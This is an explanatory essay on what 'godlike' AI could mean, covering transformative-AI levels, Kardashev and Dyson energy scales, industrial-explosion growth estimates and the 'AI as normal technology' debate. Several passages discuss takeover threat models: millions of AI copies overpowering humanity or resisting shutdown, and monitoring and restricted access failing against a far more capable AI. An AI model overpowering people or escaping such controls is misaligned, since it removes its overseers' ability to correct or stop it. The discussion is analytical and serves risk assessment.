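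### Transforming society

A third bar is how much an AI changes society, regardless of how intelligent or dangerous it is. AI that meets this bar is usually called "transformative AI". An early definition, which Karnofsky gave in 2016, was AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers used the term much more loosely, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) divided it into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

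| Level | What could change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The basic measures of human progress and well-being, or trends that once seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

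Every level requires change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Nobody can return warfare to its state before nuclear weapons, and trying to abolish electricity would probably kill huge numbers of people. Irreversibility alone is a weak requirement, because the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878, has proved almost impossible to replace and few people would call it a revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also look at extremity, meaning how large a change is, and breadth, meaning how many parts of life it affects, which is a few for nuclear weapons and nearly all for electricity. Only the industrial revolution clearly bent the long-run curves for both economic output and the capacity to make war.

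This bar can be much lower than the other two. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that wider use of existing surveillance software or swarms of armed drones could be narrowly transformative without any technical advance. Even the radical level might not require a single human-like mind, since many separate programs could together take over most jobs. The lower bar is useful for planning, because a government that waits for a superintelligence before it prepares could miss a permanent change in policing made possible by much simpler software.

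The levels depend on AI's *potential* to change society, which is hard to judge in advance. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines long before anyone could have known they would help start an industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that a radical change could arrive without the lower levels coming first, so people may not get advance notice from milder changes.

### A million expert copies

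Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI that matches human experts in nearly all cognitive work, which puts each copy at step 3 of the capability ladder. The copies think at human speed but never rest. A person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, while a copy works 8,760, so the million copies could do about as many hours of work as 4.4 million human experts.

Each copy only matches experts, so no single copy outperforms people in Bostrom's sense, but the copies together might. Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances, so their imaginary contest is a fair test of the group. If the human side has 20,000 experts, they would do 200,000 years of work in their ten years. The copies could do the same amount in about 17 days, and they would have a year.

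Hours of work are a good guide to what many AI copies can achieve only if the problem divides into parts that can be done at the same time. A million copies could check a million possible drug molecules in a simulation very quickly. They would do much worse at a proof in which each step depends on the one before, because it would take them as long as it would take one copy. Identical copies may also have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups gain from the diversity of their specialists, but leave open how far a group of similar AIs can do the same.

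Human science suggests that extra minds can bring disappointing returns. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. He blamed organisation, because nobody can read or even notice most of what other scientists publish. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. He had done a simple early experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and each publishable experiment after it was much harder. These are forum comments, not published studies. AI copies that share everything they learn could largely avoid the organisational problem, but they would still have to do the harder experiments.

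The copies could therefore do more work than any individual expert and many organisations, but it is unclear whether they would meet the standard for ASI. The case that they would is much stronger if each copy also ran a hundred times faster than a person. Reasoning that takes a human ten years would then take about five weeks, and the main remaining delays would be physical, such as waiting for cells to grow.

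A million copies would be far fewer than the roughly 300 million Karnofsky starts with in his argument that AI could overpower humanity. They would equal one five-thousandth of the world's working-age population. He would probably answer that a million is a starting point. If the number doubled every six months, it would pass 300 million in a little over four years. What the copies control also matters. A million AIs that prepare tax returns under supervision are no military threat, but a million that run power stations and armed drones would be close to what Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call supernumerosity.

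The copies would very probably reach the lowest level of transformation. They would outnumber Google's staff at the time Karnofsky wrote by more than three to one, which is enough to permanently change a field such as software or drug design. Whether they reached the higher levels would depend on whether their number could grow beyond a million. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect radical change to come from systems that can do most economically valuable work. An expert-level AI that anyone could copy cheaply would have that potential, but one million copies would be too few to replace most of the world's workers.

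These verdicts lead to different priorities. Someone who follows Bostrom would see the copies as a step towards something more important and watch for a faster or better kind of mind. Karnofsky would want to know how quickly the copies could multiply and whether anyone could shut them down. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would have reason to ask which weapons and industries people had let the copies control. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would start preparing the affected industries at once, even if the copies always obeyed.

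### The choices inside each bar

Critics can object that these bars are less definite than they sound, because each depends on choices about which people to compare AI with, which tasks to include and how large a margin to require. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an earlier guide in the series on Bostrom's book, raises such questions about the phrase "human-level", including whether it would apply to AIs that replaced nearly everyone at work because they were cheap, although they often did the job worse. If replacing workers in this way were enough, farm machinery might have reached human level long ago, because most people once worked on farms.

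The same difficulty affects the bars for godlike AI. Bostrom's early definition compares a superintelligence with the best individual brains, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of experts working together. An AI could pass one test and fail the other by a wide margin. The Legg-Hutter score also has this problem, because a program's length depends partly on the programming language. If switching languages made one environment's description ten bits longer, that environment's weight would fall by a factor of 1,024. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language, which theorists often treat as irrelevant, may matter in practice.

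Applying the overpowering bar requires a definition of defeat. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Many people would call an AI that governed the world godlike, and would be alarmed by it, even if their private lives were pleasant.

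Defenders reply that rough definitions are good enough for planning. Genewein and colleagues argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so they don't need an exact line between AGI and ASI. They need only a clear gap between the two to study how AI might cross it and what might slow it down. Some critics deny that this continuum exists and consider superintelligence an incoherent idea. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne invite readers to substitute their own terms, and note that a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable.

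This reply works when the same plan makes sense wherever the line falls. Better computer security is useful against either a million expert copies or one superhuman mind, and researchers can study recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, without agreeing on exactly when the result becomes an ASI. The reply is less convincing when crossing the line triggers an action. If a treaty required companies to shut down any superintelligence, inspectors who compared AI with individual experts might order the million copies shut down, while inspectors who used the standard of Genewein and colleagues might let them run.

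## The view that the bar is engineering on the scale of planets and stars

The highest bar reserves "godlike" for technology that lets a civilisation dismantle planets or capture the output of a star. Its main attraction is that inspectors could apply it by measuring power, without deciding which humans to compare a machine with. A watt is the same amount of power whoever uses it and however good their tools become. The bar also suits a common idea of what gods do, since in many creation stories they make the sky and the earth, which is a much larger job than outwitting people.

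Physicists and astronomers developed this kind of measure in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to work out what an advanced alien civilisation would look like from Earth.

### Dyson's shell and Kardashev's types

In 1960 astronomers were beginning to listen for alien radio signals, and Freeman Dyson wanted a method that would also find aliens who didn't transmit. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page paper he published that year, he reasoned that any civilisation astronomers could detect would probably be millions of years old. It would therefore have had time to grow as far as its supplies of matter and energy allowed.

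Dyson used the solar system to show that such growth is not absurd. At 1% a year, population and industry would grow a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's material would form a shell two or three metres thick if it were spread over a sphere with twice the radius of Earth's orbit. The shell would be thick enough to live on and to hold machinery for using the sunlight reaching its inner side.

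All the energy such a civilisation used would end up as heat. A shell at 200 to 300 kelvin (roughly −70 to 30 °C) would give off that heat as infrared light with a wavelength of about ten microns, so Dyson proposed that astronomers search for it. He said explicitly that he was not predicting what would happen in our solar system, so it would be wrong to cite him as having forecast a shell around the Sun. Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022) reports that he called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview, though the physics doesn't depend on how seriously he took it.

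In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by their energy use. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) explains that he was estimating how much power aliens could put into a radio transmitter. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reprints his three types. A Type I civilization has roughly the technology humanity had in 1964. Type II can harness the energy of its own star, for example by building a Dyson sphere, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy.

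By that definition humanity was already Type I in 1964. Many people now use "Type I" for a civilisation that can use all the sunlight its planet receives, but the earliest example Gurses cites is from 1994. So even with a measurable quantity, people still have to choose a threshold, and here they raised it, sometimes without noticing.

The astronomer Carl Sagan filled in the gaps between the types in 1973. In a passage that *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) quotes, he made Type 1.0 a civilisation using 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 one using 10^17 watts, and so on. Later writers expressed his proposal as a formula:

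K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power in watts, and log10 P is the exponent that turns 10 into P, so it is 16 when P is 10^16. Gurses puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm is 13.28, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, whose logarithm is 26.58, so a civilisation that captured all of it would have a K of 2.06.

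| What uses or supplies the power | Power in watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| The world's data centres, 2025 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 0.51 |
| Humanity in 1964 (Kardashev's Type I) | 4 × 10^12 | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 |
| Sagan's Type 1.0 | 10^16 | 1.00 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 3.16 |

K is easy to misread because the scale is logarithmic. Humanity would have to increase its energy use more than 500-fold to get from 0.73 to Type 1.0, even though 0.73 looks like nearly three quarters of the way there. Authors also define K in slightly different ways. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that these definitions give humanity scores from 0.55 to 0.76. Its own figure is about 0.67 for 19.6 terawatts, which would be 0.73 under Sagan's formula. These authors agree on how much power humanity uses, so it is safer to state arguments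 in watts than in K.

### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's power output is about 2 × 10^13 times humanity's rate of energy use. Humanity would have to double its energy use about 44 times to use the Sun's entire output, since 2^44 is about 1.8 × 10^13.

How long that takes depends on the doubling time. At 3% growth a year, energy use doubles every 23.4 years, and 44 doublings take roughly 1,030 years. At one doubling a month, they take under four years. Kardashev assumed 1% growth a year, at which they would take about 3,000 years, but *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) reports that this assumption diverges substantially from six decades of energy data. His 1964 figure and the 2025 figure imply average growth of about 2.6% a year, at which they would take about 1,200 years.

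This sum ignores physics, and on Earth the first serious problem is heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model a planet whose temperature settles at the point where the energy coming in equals the energy going out:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, A is the fraction of it the planet reflects, and Q is the waste heat from technology per square metre. T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and τ describes how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. Today Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible compared with the 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added.

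But Earth absorbs an average of only about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and waste heat would match that after 12 or 13 doublings. The left side of the equation would then be twice as large, so T would rise by a factor of the fourth root of 2, or 19%. That would raise the average surface temperature from about 15 °C to nearly 70 °C. This would take around 300 years at 3% annual growth, or about a year at one doubling a month. Balbi and Lingam find that even growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

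The equation treats waste heat as an addition to sunlight, which is right for fossil and nuclear energy. Solar panels heat a planet much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more than the planet receives. In either case, about 30 of the 44 doublings would have to happen in space.

Growth also requires ore, machines, and time to move and process materials. The calculation assumes demand for the energy and a constant doubling time, but a rate that is possible for power stations in Arizona may not be possible for mines on Mercury.

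People can therefore agree that a Dyson swarm is the right bar for "godlike" and still disagree about whether AI will make one possible soon. Those who expect it to take a thousand years imagine an economy that keeps growing at the speed of human institutions, while those who expect it in four imagine AI doing the research and machines building more machines.

### How fast a swarm could grow

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicts that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably invent technology radically faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into this process they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (quoted in Denain and Ho, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, 2026).

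Her claim is about developing these technologies, not about how much energy a civilisation uses. A working molecular factory would reach step 5 of the capability ladder, but capturing a star's output would still require an enormous amount of construction. The question is how long that would take once the machines existed.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to answer this question with exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their Dyson swarm would most likely consist of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. Because the collectors are separate, they bear no great internal forces and don't need the exotic materials that a rigid shell might. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of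 iron half a millimetre thick.

The hard part is taking Mercury apart, and Armstrong and Sandberg propose to do it with a feedback loop:

1. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight that the panels receive becomes usable energy, and a tenth of that energy throws material into space. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules.
3. Half of the material is suitable for collectors. Processing it and putting the collectors in orbit takes five years.
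4. The new collectors beam their energy back to Mercury, where machines use it to mine more material.

A rough calculation shows why the collector area grows so quickly. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion usable watts. The tenth of that power used for lifting material can launch about 33 kilograms a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that material is enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. If every five-year cycle multiplies the area by 670, six cycles are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four years.

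If each cycle took fifty years instead of five, the same rough calculation would give a little over two centuries, about seven times as long. The increase is less than tenfold because the machines would also have longer to mine in each cycle. The result also depends on whether the loop can run by itself. If one essential component had to come from Earth, its supply would limit growth.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the swarm could launch self-replicating probes towards every galaxy within reach using at most six hours of the Sun's output, after losses. This assumes that the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, and nobody knows how to build such a machine. With a 500-tonne version, closer to a design from 1980, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

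Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions also limit what their 31-year figure can show about AI. They treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausibly available "over the next few millennia", and they count the 31 years from when a fully automated mine and factory are already working on Mercury. They admit that showing a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than estimating when anyone could build it. Their calculation is good evidence that a swarm could grow within a human lifetime once that equipment was running, but Cotra needs a further argument that superhuman AI could get to that point in a few years.

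### Solar panels that replace themselves in days

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has studied growth on a smaller scale. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without further technical breakthroughs. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, he asks how much faster such an economy could grow with better energy technology.

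Binder's main measure is energy payback time, the time a power system needs to generate the energy that went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to build more of them. Binder estimates that today's large solar farms have a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the equipment and inputs needed to build them.

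Much of the material in a present-day solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. That durability is wasted in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Binder designs panels to last one year. His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Steel staples hold it down. Two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, generate the electricity. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust-like compounds into iron, supply power at night. With the batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines included, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

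Factories also take energy to build, and some of the energy must be used days before a panel produces anything. When Binder accounts for both, the shortest possible doubling time is 9 to 23 days, depending on the version of the design. Adding up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain raises the upper end only to about a month.

This supports part of the fast schedule, since physics doesn't prevent energy production on Earth from doubling within a month. But at about 100 terawatts, some five times today's world energy use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. At one doubling every 16 days, that would happen in about six weeks. Seawater could supply iodine, and Binder thinks other designs could avoid caesium, but tin becomes scarce at around 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the land on Earth with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which gives a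 K of 0.98. The remaining 36 or so of the 44 doublings would have to come from something other than plastic film on the ground.

The doubling times are also limits on only one sector. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but he leaves open whether robots and computer chips could multiply as quickly, given their long and complicated supply chains. The design allows for decades of engineering advances, and one catalyst in the batteries has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair reading, since a limit of 23 days per doubling doesn't rule out actual doubling times of decades.

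Some people who expect very fast growth also expect a delay before it begins. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. It projects that physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks, but that this expansion will start later and proceed more slowly than the rapid improvement in AI.

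### The difficulty of particular technologies

Denain and Ho divide the argument that science-fiction technology will arrive quickly into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough highly capable AIs could then develop almost anything within a few years, which they think hardly anyone has examined. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, so it makes little sense to assume that every future technology would arrive equally soon after superhuman AI.

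They propose a three-step method:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can operate.
3. Estimate how long these workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

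Denain and Ho argue that little existing work does this. Economists usually predict growth in economic output, from which it is hard to infer whether anyone has built a particular machine. Others point to fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but this is weak evidence about how fast factories could multiply. The exploratory engineers come closest, though they rarely state what they assume about AI. Denain and Ho could think of only one public example that does, Binder's work on energy.

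Another objection is that nobody can foresee technology that far ahead. Denain and Ho answer that people sometimes have. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke worked out how satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years early. Denain and Ho acknowledge that they picked successes, but say their task is easier than forecasting because it mainly involves finding a plausible engineering route, not a date.

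This reply does not fully defend the method. Cotra's claim is about dates, and the third step requires estimating a length of time. Tsiolkovsky was right about what rockets could do, but he could not have used his equation to predict the 41-year wait. Research with explicit assumptions about AI could still rule out some schedules, for example by showing that a probe needs a series of tests that no amount of thinking can shorten.

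The remaining objection is that people can't model a mind much cleverer than their own. Denain and Ho suggest modelling a weaker one. Suppose there were a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too. But if the billion experts would fail, smarter AIs might still succeed, and researchers would learn only which extra ability matters. Denain and Ho accept this, and value such results because they give the two sides something specific to argue about.

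### Chaos, prediction and control

Jeffrey Heninger approaches the limits of AI from physics. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, which he wrote with Aysja Johnson, he argues that even a mind with unlimited computing power couldn't predict some things. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If δ is the error in today's measurements, Δ is the largest error a forecaster can accept, and λ is the rate at which errors grow, then useful forecasts last for about

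t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Because the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, even large gains in precision extend it only slightly. If errors double every day, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only ten days. Weather forecasts, Heninger writes, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum mechanics also prevents perfectly precise measurement, so there is always some error that can grow. A superintelligence may still be able to predict averages and other statistics, though not for every chaotic system.

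Heninger thinks the human brain is probably chaotic enough to make some important behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. This is much less certain than his claims about weather. He acknowledges that individual neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and that nobody has settled which is true of the brain as a whole.

Readers of the post replied that control often doesn't need prediction. People can't forecast next month's weather, but they have learned to live with whatever weather comes. A good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path is hardest to predict. One reader argued that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer because a tiny push can have large effects. Others answered that steering works only while the controller keeps measuring and correcting, and that the system soon drifts if the controller loses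 contact. A less intelligent opponent who reacts faster may also be able to cancel each push.

The reply about control is convincing for a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg give their collectors large energy reserves for course corrections, so the operators wouldn't have to calculate every orbit centuries ahead. Chaos is more of a problem for Cotra's timetable. If a new machine's behaviour depends on chaotic processes such as turbulent flow, its designers may have to build and test it to learn whether it works. A faster mind could design better tests but would still have to wait for some of the results.

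### What the high bar does to debates about AI

Today's AI looks minor by this standard. Gurses calculates that data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025. Generating that electricity took about 130 gigawatts of primary energy, or 0.7% of the world's supply, and much of it went to ordinary computing rather than AI. If every data centre closed, humanity's Kardashev rating would fall by about 0.0003. An AI agent that finds serious flaws in a web browser or solves a famous mathematical problem doesn't visibly change the rating.

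By this bar, therefore, nothing godlike is in sight, but that doesn't mean we are safe. If an AI took control of every government tomorrow, K would still be 0.73. An engineered pandemic wouldn't change K either, at least until energy use began to fall. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* calls the scale a crude but functional way to quantify how detectable a civilisation is, but a machine can be dangerous without being visible from another star.

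Energy is also an incomplete measure of technological capability, because people can learn to do more with each joule. The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a rival scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects of their own size down through genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. Molecular manufacturing would count as a great achievement on Barrow's scale even if it used little power. Gurses combines the two approaches by dividing the power a civilisation uses by the energy it needs to set a two-valued property of matter, such as a bit in a computer, to a chosen value. The energy per logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion since 1950. Modern AI would be impossible without this improvement, which Kardashev's scale does not measure.

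Making the scale more relevant to AI can bring back the problem of choosing which humans to compare a machine with, which the scale was meant to avoid. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) keeps Kardashev's idea of levels but scores machines on ten abilities, including planning, memory and self-revision. These scores are much more informative about an AI agent than its energy use, but they need human reference points, such as the performance of a team of experts.

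The high bar has almost the opposite effect on people who expect AI to reach it soon. If Dyson swarms and nanotechnology will follow within a few years of superhuman AI, then unemployment, new medicines and changes in education all belong to a short transition. Plans that take twenty years to produce results look pointless, and almost the only thing worth influencing is how the transition ends. This follows only if the whole sequence is fast. At Binder's rate for existing technology, one doubling a year, 44 doublings would take 44 years, about the length of a career, even if growth never slowed.

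## The view that the word should be dropped

The three bars above all assume that "godlike" marks a level of power worth naming. Some critics would rather not use such words at all. One objection is that there is no single scale on which a machine could reach that level. Another is that religious language suggests ideas, such as omniscience and helplessness, that aren't part of any of the three bars. The objections are independent, because solving one problem would leave the other. Replacing "godlike" with a plain word like "superhuman" would avoid the religious language but still leave no scale, and the word would sound just as religious if power were measured in watts.

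### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case against a single scale in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises them as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. They were criticising talk of superintelligence rather than the word "godlike", but their argument bears on both.

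Narayanan and Kapoor object to the common picture of superintelligence, which ranks species from the least to the most intelligent and places future AI far above humans. They argue that intelligence isn't well defined across species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. They also think it is the wrong thing to measure. In a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they write that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for AI's effects.

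People owe much of this power to their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a prehistoric savanna-dweller who travelled to the present couldn't predict an election. Modern forecasters can do much better because they have polls, statistics and training. AI is one more tool, so advances in AI will often make people more capable too. If a model finds flaws in software faster than any engineer, engineers who use it will also find flaws faster. We would therefore learn little from a contest between AI and unaided humans. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

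This argument is stronger against Hogarth's "God-like AI", which refers to a machine considered by itself, than against Wilson's "god-like technology". Wilson's phrase refers to humanity's power over nature, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want people to study.

The argument has a gap, though, because a tool adds to a person's power only while that person controls it. Suppose a general approves every target that an AI suggests without reading the list. The general and the AI are very powerful together, but crediting the general with that power would be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that people can stay in control. They think this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and they recommend methods such as auditing AI systems, monitoring them and giving each one only the access it needs.

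Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on power also leads them to reject thresholds. In their newsletter, named *AI as Normal Technology* after the essay, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, and deployment in high-stakes work is slow. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to wait before deploying a new model, however capable it is.

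### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project answers the argument about scales with a joke from a 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a human, even though size, like intelligence, isn't well defined. People could compare height, weight or volume, and a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

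This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. One thing can be larger than another without a single scale of size, as long as it is larger on every measure anyone cares about. If it is larger on some measures and smaller on others, the comparison has no clear answer until someone decides how much each measure counts. Today's AI agents are closer to this mixed case. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores far higher on hard mathematics than on everyday workflows. But "more intelligent than humanity" could still clearly describe a later system that was better at everything.

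The joke doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far outperform humans at relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because a computer gains so much from searching many moves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some events are partly random, and they think humans are already close to the limit this sets.

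The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason for this limit to fall at the human level. Evolution didn't select people for winning forecasting contests. The best human performance also keeps rising. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters, but researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then found that teams of them did better still.

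Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that the limit was fixed, regard this history as evidence for their view, because better data, training and tools made the improvement possible. They claim that forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a trained team with simple software can come close to the best possible accuracy. Experiments can test this prediction about particular tasks without settling what intelligence is. But it covers only part of what makes an AI powerful, since a machine that predicted elections no better than people do could still be far better at breaking into computers.

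The two camps also disagree about how quickly ability turns into power. The AI Futures Project argues that the speed will depend on the boldest users, not the most cautious ones. It cites a study which found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may distrust sepsis tools. The most important users in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can adopt a new model almost at once, with little regulation to slow them down.

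Doctors' use of chatbots is good evidence that AI spreads fast, but weaker evidence that it gains power, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. AI companies are a more serious case, because they can let models do research with less and less supervision, and that research may produce a more capable model.

To explain the limits of AI control, the AI Futures Project borrows a comparison from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided security threats into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. A good password keeps out most attackers, but it won't stop a spy agency that is determined to get your data. The AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is near human level but wouldn't stop a much more capable AI, so developers would need to make sure that the AI didn't want to attack them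 in the first place.

If it is right, adding AI to a person's tools doesn't always make the person more powerful, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adding AI usually does. This disagreement matters more than the one about defining intelligence, and neither side can settle it by choosing a better word.

### What the two sides now agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that the reply mostly "talks past us". Two months later, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed to treat AI as a normal technology until "strong AGI", defined as systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all.

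Narayanan and Kapoor have made a real concession by accepting a description of AI clear enough to show what would prove their framework wrong. They haven't accepted that a laboratory could build strong AGI by making language models larger. In their view, strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together, and developing it would take slow feedback from the real world. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research.

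Both sides also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and data centres. This fits the argument from power quite well, because the same model is much more dangerous with access to weapons than without it. But it doesn't support the claim that ability is unimportant, because a device as simple as a thermostat, though also unsafe with access to missiles, wouldn't plan an attack.

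### What religious language adds

Someone might accept that there is a clear level of power worth naming and still object to naming it after gods. *AI and the Metaphor of the Divine* (Bylieva and Nordmann, 2023) examines four parts of the comparison.

Creation is the most flattering to humans, who resemble God when they make something that can act for itself, though the resemblance is complete only when it rebels. Omniscience comes from AI's ability to analyse huge amounts of data about people's lives. Mystery comes from machine learning, which can produce a useful answer that even specialists can't fully explain. Bylieva and Nordmann suggest that this makes people trust the machine more, because they assume it can't be wrong and have no way to check. The last part is theodicy, the old problem of how evil can exist if God is all-knowing, all-powerful and good. With AI, the worry is that it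 might be all-knowing and all-powerful without being good.

Bylieva and Nordmann worry that people who think an AI knows best may let it choose for them and feel relieved of responsibility for the result. Yet they trace most of the unethical behaviour people see in AI today to human decisions, such as training a system on biased material. A bank that rejects a loan because "the AI decided" has chosen to use that AI and could stop.

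They ask whether people who hear AI described as godlike should become atheists about it, or at least agnostics. One way would be to think of AI as an alien intelligence that relies on statistics and large data sets and far exceeds human powers in some ways but is not all-knowing. This description usefully avoids ranking humans and machines. But an alien that was far better than people at cyberattacks would be dangerous whether or not anyone regarded it as superior.

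Enthusiasts use this kind of language too. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that some writers treat AGI less as a technology than as what the investor Marc Andreessen called "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". In such accounts, AGI dissolves flawed human institutions and leaves only progress. People who believe this have as little reason to repair those institutions as people who believe that AI will inevitably destroy them.

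### Two experiments on gods and robots

Whether people really connect AI with gods is a question for psychology. Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, tested it twice in France.

Spatola and Urbanska's first experiment was an online survey of 76 psychology students, whose average age was 19. The students rated gods, AI, robots, humans and animals on ten questions each, using a scale from 1 to 7. Six questions measured positive attitudes, such as whether they could trust the entity to protect them. Four measured anger and disappointment, such as whether they could see it as bad. Spatola and Urbanska then used a statistical method to group the entities by how similar the answers were.

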